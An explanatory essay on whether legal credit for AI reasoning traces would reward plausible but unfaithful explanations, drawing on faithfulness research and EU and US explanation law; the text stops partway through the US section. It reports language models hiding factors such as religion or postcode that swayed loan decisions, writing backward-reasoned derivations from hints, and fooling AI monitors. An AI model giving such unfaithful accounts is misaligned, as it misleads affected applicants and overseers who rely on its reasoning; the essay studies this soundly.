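# Would legal rewards for AI reasoning traces produce plausible but unfaithful explanations?

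## What a reasoning trace is and what makes it faithful

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. Most leading AI models now write one by default. It often reads like the notes of a person working through a problem, who restates the question, tries an approach, checks a figure and drops an argument that fails.

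A reasoning trace looks like a statement of reasons, which is why it interests lawyers. Some laws impose an explanation duty, an obligation to give reasons for an automated decision. Other rules and proposals offer what can be called trace credit, a legal advantage for having a readable trace, such as lower damages, a lighter burden of proof or a finding of compliance. A developer who wants this advantage can try to make its traces more accurate about what produced the answer, or make them read better. Whether trace credit would push developers toward making traces read better depends partly on how models come to write them.

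### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from the user's question and whatever it has already written, adds the token to the text, and starts again. Each calculation passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work the model can do before any single token. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit because later calculations can use them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the trace as working memory for this reason. In the transformer design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the written text.

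*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. When it computes the answer, its input includes all the earlier lines.

A model can still ignore its trace when it answers, because it can also read the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer. One runs from the prompt through the trace, and the other is a shortcut that goes straight from the prompt to the answer without using the trace. On a hard enough problem, the model cannot take the shortcut because it cannot do the work without writing it down. On easier problems, as Korbak and colleagues note, a model may write out its reasoning only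 out of habit. Many legally important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan on a one-page application, are probably among the easier problems.

Developers strengthen the habit through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the usual version, the score depends only on the final answer, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) says that such training mainly optimizes the correctness of that answer. The trace changes only indirectly, as ways of writing that tend to come before right answers become more common, whatever they look like. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the trace ungraded, because it may then contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as a stated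 intention to cheat.

A developer can also grade the trace itself for brevity, valid steps, style or the absence of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make the trace a less accurate report of how the model reaches its decisions, but say it could also teach models to reason more safely. Optimization pressure is any process, in training or in choosing between models, that makes traces with a certain feature more common. A legal reward would create this pressure if developers trained or chose models to earn it.

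### Three texts that could count as the explanation

A person who asks a lender for "the model's reasoning" could receive the raw trace, a displayed summary or a post-hoc explanation. The raw trace is the text as the model wrote it. A displayed summary is a shortened or rewritten version that users see instead. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a person or system produces after the decision.

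Customers of the best-known commercial models cannot read the raw trace. Anthropic says in *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation for Claude, that a different model summarizes the trace and that no setting returns the original. Its newer models return no reasoning text by default, and the full reasoning reaches the customer only in encrypted form. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an optional summary. A lender that builds its loan system on either company's models therefore has at most a readable summary, and any dispute about the raw trace would have to involve the model's developer. A lender that runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can keep the raw trace.

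*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks such texts by their distance from the model's internal computation. Each step away can lose information or add distortion. A summary may leave out the raw trace's hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which makes the trace seem more coherent than it was. An explanation for the public may be shaped further by the aim of being clear, following company policy or persuading readers. The paper's experiments cover only internal computation and raw traces, so these warnings about summaries and public explanations rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

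A post-hoc explanation can come from a different system than the one that made the decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals by separate rule systems, including the eligibility rules for US public housing. Such explanations can be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct the reasons from the policy and the application. If a statute gives credit for "the system's explanation" without specifying which text it means, the company can choose, and the texts least connected to the computation behind the decision are probably the easiest to polish.

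### Faithful, plausible, legible, monitorable

An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what caused the output and how. It is plausible when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A trace is legible when a person can read and follow it. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour.

Barez and colleagues cite a small example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, found that it solved 36 + 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When a user asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A reader has no reason to doubt this account, since schools teach addition that way, but it leaves out the lookup.

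A trace may also reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out. Suppose a model leaves out the third side of the triangle, adds 5 and 12, writes exactly that and answers 17 cm. Its trace is faithful but unconvincing to anyone who knows basic geometry.

Legibility is a weaker property than either. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count a trace as legible if a person can follow it, even when the reasoning is confused or gives no useful information about the final output. They separately score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A trace in a language other than the user's scores zero for legibility but can still get full marks for coverage. All five models they tested scored above 97% for legibility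 on hard problems that the models had answered correctly. A legal reward for legibility alone would therefore have rewarded a property those models already had.

Unlike the other three, monitorability depends on who is reading the trace and what they are looking for. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a panel of three AI judges assessed another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model, they agreed with human reviewers 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have produced 53% agreement. All three judges accepted one coherent, easy-to-follow analysis which claimed that stray null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character.

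A trace can also be useful to a monitor while leaving out much of what caused the model's behavior. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor can flag the misbehavior from such a phrase alone. A monitor's success doesn't prove that a trace is accurate, either. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked a monitor whether a false appeal to an expert had changed a model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but so was a simple rule that used only the final answer.

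*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures monitorability by whether a reader can recover one chosen property from the trace, and faithfulness by whether the trace helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. Monitorability may be enough for a safety team, but a refused applicant who wants to know what would happen if she changed something in her application needs faithfulness. Faithfulness is also harder to establish. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. The available tests are therefore indirect, and most of them change something and observe what the model does.

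### Four conditions and a refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans. One applicant's monthly debt payments are 40% of her monthly income, a figure called the debt-to-income ratio. The model refuses the loan, and the reason given in its trace is that this ratio is too high. But her postcode made the difference, because the model would have approved the loan if she had the same finances and an address across town.

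Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a real case of this. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused one application and approved the other. The same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the refusal's trace and a minor one in the approval's, and neither trace cited religion as a factor. Over 2,500 applications the effect was small, 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions, but the sentence about religion decided the outcome for any applicant whose result flipped.

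Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful trace. The first is causal relevance, which requires each stated step to make a difference to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the model's answer unchanged, the step had no effect. In the loan example, the ratio step would fail this test if the trace were changed to call the ratio comfortable and the model still refused. But the applicant may have been a borderline case, refused because of both her ratio and her postcode. The ratio step would then be causally relevant, and what the trace says would be true, though it leaves out the postcode.

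A trace meets the test of causal dependence if the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on something else that the reasoning hides. Barez and colleagues add a false hint to the triangle prompt, saying that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The loan trace fails in the same way if the postcode alone determined the decision. If the applicant was close to the approval threshold, the decision depended partly on the stated reasoning, because a lower ratio would have brought approval, but so would a different address.

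Completeness requires the trace to disclose all the critical causes, which the loan trace fails to do on either version of the facts. An omission can do harm even when everything in the explanation is true. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact barred admission. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, mostly for refusals with several reasons, 37% would have left an applicant who acted on them facing another refusal. The loan applicant could likewise pay off some of her debts and still have the postcode count against her.

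A trace can be complete without describing every internal computation. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct causal abstraction, which is a simplified model of the computation that keeps the parts that affect the result. The loan trace can leave out the arithmetic the model uses to process the figure "40%", but it has to mention the postcode, because changing the postcode changes the result.

The last condition, soundness, is that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, logical or legal. A trace fails this condition if, for example, it gives the triangle's third side as 16 cm and then adds 13 cm instead, without noting a correction. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile. Under their short definition,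 a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. This definition leaves out soundness and suits legal disputes better. For example, if a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode and the trace records that, the trace is faithful, even though the lender may face a discrimination claim.

The trace in the example meets the soundness condition, because a high debt-to-income ratio is an ordinary reason to refuse credit. Soundness is also the easiest condition to check from the text alone. To see that the trace is incomplete, the reader has to know what the model would have decided if the applicant had a different postcode.

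One objection is that people misreport their reasons too, so the standard is stricter for a machine than for a loan officer. Barez and colleagues reply that documents and other direct evidence can check human reasons in critical fields, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person's mind. They add that people do not normally learn to separate their real thoughts from their stated ones, whereas training can teach a model to do so, deliberately or by accident. If they are right about training, the incentives of whoever trains the model matter a great deal.

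### The chain from legal credit to the reader

Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that showing traces to users could create pressure to train the traces to "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational risks. They made no recommendation either way.

The worry involves five steps. A legal rule gives credit for a trace. The developer decides to earn the credit by improving how the trace reads. The developer then trains the model, rewarding that kind of text. The resulting trace gives a better account of the debt-to-income ratio but still omits the postcode. Finally, a reader, such as a judge, a regulator or the applicant, believes it. A developer could also skip the training and rework only the displayed summary, leaving the raw trace unchanged.

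Any of these links may fail. The rule might reward only traces that pass a test of accuracy. The developer might find the credit too small to pursue, or might earn it by stopping the model from using postcodes. Training on the text might make it more accurate, or the model might rely on the trace so heavily in its work that the two cannot differ much. The reader might have the application rerun with a different postcode. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about traces should mark each link behind it as supported, unsupported or assumed, and should withhold the conclusion if a link it needs is unsupported. That method suits this chain because evidence that training can distort a trace does not show that the trace would fool a court, or that a developer would have any reason to try.

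## How often today's traces leave out what drove the answer

Models' reasoning traces already omit some factors that changed their answers, even without legal rewards for how the traces read. Anyone who blames such rewards for unfaithful traces therefore has to show that they would make these omissions more common. Published estimates of how often the omissions occur vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things.

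### Hint tests

Most of the figures come from hint tests. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and looks at the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a complete trace would mention it.

The method dates from 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples whose correct answer always had the same letter (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues used a different test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting traces short after each sentence and having the model answer from what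 remained. If the answer stopped changing early on, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest.

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran hint tests on two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long traces, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates are low, but models without this training may do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, across different types of cue. In its tests, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

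*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different scoring method gave 82.6% overall. Newer models acknowledged hints more often in the two families where Young could compare generations, but larger models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones.

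DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed since. A rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

Traces acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. In a lender's files, a colleague's note recommending refusal is probably more like the professor's opinion than the leaked answer key.

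Young also searched traces and final answers for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it made a difference. But the gap is large, and a customer who cannot see the raw trace may have little besides the answer to judge by. Young did not test displayed summaries, which might preserve more of what the trace says about the hint.

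*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In December 2025, Mehta gave 11 models questions with false hints, and their responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates include trials where the model ignored the hint, so they don't show how often responses left out a hint that drove the answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention a tag that marked another option as verified. The tag did not change the answer, so a faithful explanation did not need to mention it.

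When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of these trials. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission, but the question was leading. In another experiment, Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, and they reported hints 68.2% of the time. A rule that rewarded disclosures might likewise produce false ones. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

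None of these hint tests covers a model released after early 2026, so the rates may not hold for the models now on sale.

### Ordinary prompts

Loan applications don't come with an answer key, so hint tests don't show how often traces mislead in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions instead. They gave 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" In each pair, the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other.

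When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India was south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model compared hemispheres and correctly said no, an answer it gave in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might convince someone who read only that trace.

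Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did far better on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs. They acknowledge that these results could also arise because rewording a question changes the facts a model recalls. As evidence against this, they found that the model's internal state partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began.

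Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is consistent with its 25% on hint tests because the two figures cover different cases. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which probably contained nothing to make the model go wrong, while the 25% covers only cases where something had already swayed the answer. The first kind of figure is more useful for estimating a lender's overall error rate. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her needs the second kind, because she wants to know whether the trace would have mentioned it.

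The loan study described earlier, by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, comes closer to legal use. It also covered hiring and university admissions, and it tested seven models. The researchers called a factor unverbalized if its effect on decisions was statistically significant and the traces cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Every model had at least one such factor. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women when the applications differed only in names and pronouns, and the hidden effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description mentioned no language.

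The traces did cite most of the factors the researchers tried. On loan decisions, a filter for commonly cited factors removed about 97% of the candidates for both QwQ-32B and a related model without reasoning training. The two models also had the same number of hidden factors. So the advantage Chua and Evans found for reasoning models may not carry over to decisions like these.

A trace can also cite a factor without admitting its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, and in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues counted such dismissals as citing the factor, so a trace that wrongly denied relying on an applicant's ethnicity would have passed their test, although a court might consider it worse than a trace that didn't mention ethnicity at all.

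### Inside the model

All these tests infer what drove the answer from the model's behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the 36 + 59 example in the previous section, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts or operations, and followed how these affected one another and the output.

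In that example, the model described ordinary written addition and left out the lookup, though Barez and colleagues note that other features did calculate the sum. The model gave this description after answering, so it does not prove that a trace written before the answer would have the same fault. Barez and colleagues class explanations that omit such shortcuts as incomplete but not necessarily false.

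They judge another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases more harshly. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. Internally, the model had started from the hint and worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce 4. The written steps presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A reader could have found the mistake by checking that line, but nothing in the text showed where the number came from.

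### Whether hint tests overstate the problem

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any readable account has to compress it, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete even though the rest of it is true. They also warn that measuring faithfulness by whether a trace mentions the hint could encourage developers to train models to mention hints, which is a narrower goal than reporting what drove the answer.

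Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with three kinds of hint, and ran some checks on two larger models. An ordinary hint test classed at least 80% of the small models' traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one kind of hint. For that model, a different test, which made it unlearn individual steps, found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the cases the test could assess.

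Zaman and Srivastava also sampled several traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B would mention it was close to 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the model often drops the hint when it compresses its account. This is plausible, but a refused applicant normally gets one explanation, so it helps her little that another attempt might have mentioned the postcode.

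Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has that question and that trace in front of it. The two effects, averaged over many questions, are:

- direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)
- indirect effect = p(original question, trace written with the hint) − p(original question, original trace)

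The indirect effect measures only the hint's influence through the trace, because the hint is absent from the question when the model answers. With the professor hint, this effect was statistically significant for every small model on every set of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The traces therefore helped produce the answers and were not purely after-the-fact rationalizations.

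This result counters the claim that such traces have no effect on the answer, but it is of little help to a refused applicant. Suppose that her postcode leads the model to describe her debts in harsher terms, and the harsher description leads to the refusal. The trace passes the test of causal relevance because it affects the decision, but it doesn't disclose the postcode's influence. It is still incomplete by Barez and colleagues' standard, and the cause it omits is the one that matters to someone challenging the decision.

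The experiments also relied on an inaccurate automated judge to decide whether a trace mentioned the hint. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reran the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's wording, and their findings held. They do not claim that all traces are faithful, but their argument is a good reason not to infer from a 25% disclosure rate that 75% of traces are fabricated.

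### Tasks that need written steps

Another argument for trusting traces is that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out steps, those steps must be among the causes of its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this may hold for some complex tasks and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

A trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of a trace may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the text's content. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found that some models reached correct answers to hard mathematics problems through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as a proof. The same models classed the step as illogical when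 the researchers asked about it separately.

A trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out something that influenced it, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues point out. A model may need to write down an applicant's income, debts and repayments to work out her debt-to-income ratio, but her postcode can influence the model without being written down. The difficulty of a task is a reason to trust the steps in the trace, but most disputes over discrimination will concern a factor the trace leaves out.

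The typical loan or hiring decision is probably too easy to need written steps, while a complicated business loan, with several years of accounts to reconcile, would depend on them more. Written reasoning may still have some effect on the easy decisions. The hidden effects in the hiring test were smaller than the 6 to 12 points that an earlier study found with the same résumés, and Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues link this difference to evidence that reasoning before answering reduces bias. But a smaller bias is still hard for an applicant to discover if the trace does not mention it.

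Some medical decisions probably require written reasoning steps and others don't. Working out a diagnosis from a long record with conflicting test results may require them, while labelling a scan as normal or abnormal may not. This is a guess from the structure of the tasks, since none of the studies above tested clinical decisions on patients. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor could still use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but wouldn't learn from it that the model had copied the answer, a method that might fail on the next patient.

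### How many researchers rely on traces

Many researchers already treat traces as accurate accounts of what a model did. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, the latest from June 2025, and used GPT-4o to classify what each claimed about interpretability. By GPT-4o's classification, 21.7% of the papers had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. One such method is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its trace.

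That figure is probably too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the comparison gave a false-positive rate of 14.3%. This appears to be a share of only the papers that the person thought made no such claim. GPT-4o had wrongly put 10 of the 100 papers in the group that relies on traces. If the sample is typical, the true share may be closer to 12% than to 22%, leaving aside any papers that GPT-4o missed.

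Barez and colleagues gave the papers in high-stakes fields a further round of manual verification. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers relied on faithful traces, as did 3 of 13 in law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to say much about those fields.

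## Laws that require an explanation, and whether they require a true one

A lender that refuses a loan often has to tell the applicant why. In the loan example, the model's trace cites the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, although her postcode changed the outcome, and the lender could paste that trace into its refusal letter. Whether the letter would be lawful depends on where she lives, how far a person took part in the decision and how the duty is worded. Some explanation duties require only an account she can understand, while others require the real reasons, but none of these prescribes a test for whether a language model's trace contains them.

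### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, Article 22 usually lets the person contest it and have a human review it. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, must answer. A controller that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

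For years lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports a finding that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic.

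The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. At least as worded, this requires the explanation to be faithful. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, quotes a passage in which the Court refers to the result of the "actual" profiling. According to the heading of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also let her understand and challenge the decision.

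The Court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible. It ruled out handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, and a raw trace of several thousand words might fail for the same reason. A short summary of the trace would solve that problem but still leave out the postcode. The lender would then have met the requirement that anyone can check by reading the letter, that it be concise and intelligible, while still breaching its duty through an omission that no reader could detect from the letter alone.

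The Court thought it might be sufficient for the controller to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual test. A lender using a language model would have to rerun the application with changed data to find this out, so it could not rely on the trace alone. But it could still choose which data to change. It could truthfully tell a borderline applicant that she would have been approved with a ratio of 35%, without telling her that an address across town would also have led to approval.

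The judgment's headnote lists verification of the accuracy of the information among the subjects of the case, but the Court set no technical method for it. Commercial secrecy need not prevent scrutiny, because a controller that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarizes. An authority with access to the model could check the explanation by rerunning the application with a different postcode, though it might lack the staff and expertise to do so.

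These GDPR rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rules therefore probably still apply when a loan officer merely approves whatever the model recommends, but probably not when the officer really weighs the recommendation against other evidence.

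### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right that does not depend on the word "solely". According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A loan officer's involvement would not prevent the claim, provided that the decision rested on the model's output.

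Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that the GDPR takes priority where both could apply. In an opinion from the research programme AlgoSoc, written shortly before the Act's adoption, the author therefore questioned how much the new right would add, but still expected it to be useful. The right matters most for decisions that a person makes with substantial help from a model, which may well be the more common kind in banks.

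The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A pasted trace would fail the first requirement because it doesn't show whether an officer reviewed the result or how much weight the bank gave it. It would appear to meet the second because it gives a clear and relevant reason. The article does not use the word "accurate", but if the postcode decided the outcome, it was a main element of the decision, and an explanation that omits it arguably does not explain the decision at all.

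BEUC goes further and argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR carries over, because both laws use "meaningful" and both exist to let people exercise other rights. This is a reasonable argument from an organisation that wants a broad reading. A deployer could reply that lawmakers would have required correctness here if they had wanted it, since they did so elsewhere in the same Act. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information".

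Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that describe the system in general, not any one refusal. The applicant has no right to these instructions. They must cover the system's limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider that knew its model's traces often omit influential factors would probably have to warn the bank. The bank would then find it hard to present such a trace to an applicant as a full account.

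### The AI Act's timetable and penalties

That warning is not required yet. The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

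Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date. *When the agent becomes a witness*, a guide to AI evidence from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, says Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the duties to keep automatic logs have moved to the later dates. A bank may therefore have to give an explanation before its supplier has any duty under Article 13 to help. This is awkward for a bank that builds on a commercial model whose developer withholds the raw trace.

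It is also unclear how much Article 86 covers in the meantime. It refers to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that lawmakers postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 may still apply, since Annex III already lists the systems and lawmakers would hardly have let a right take effect with nothing to apply to. But the amended Article 111 also exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers all of the Act's duties except the bans in Article 5. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.

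On a strict reading, a bank that put its loan model into service in 2026 has no obligations under Article 86 now, and will have none in 2028 if the design stays the same. The exemption may not last long for systems built on language models, because suppliers replace these models often and a replacement could count as a significant change. Until the exemption ends, a refused applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can. Before December 2027, the main effect of Article 86 may be that banks write the templates they will use later. BEUC wants official guidelines for this period and warns that the right could otherwise become "a purely formal obligation". None of its four main recommendations includes a way to check whether an explanation is accurate.

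Penalties are weaker for Article 86 than for most of the Act. The amended Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed provisions. These include providers' duties, including those under Article 13, but not Article 86, so member states have to set their own penalties for withholding an explanation or giving a faulty one. In summer 2026, FPF found that several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities that would supervise AI systems.

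The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, has broader powers, but over fewer companies. It supervises AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and deployers in the same corporate group, with exceptions for some sectors. It can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not. A technology company that used its own model to screen job applicants might fall under this rule, but a bank that buys access to someone else's model would not.

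Article 99 also penalizes incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request for information, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. There is no matching fine for giving a misleading explanation to the person the decision affects. If a bank sent the same faulty trace to the applicant and a regulator, it would face a specified EU-level fine only for the copy it sent to the regulator.

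### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and the law they follow sets the most explicit accuracy standard of those compared here. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover any creditor that takes "adverse action" on an application, such as refusing it. The creditor generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. A creditor that doesn't comply can face regulatory enforcement and a lawsuit for damages.

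The reasons must be the principal ones. A notice that the applicant fell short of the creditor's internal standards, or failed to reach a qualifying score, is not specific enough. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a decision relies on a credit scoring system, the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The creditor must disclose the actual reason (the commentary's example is the age of a car) even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

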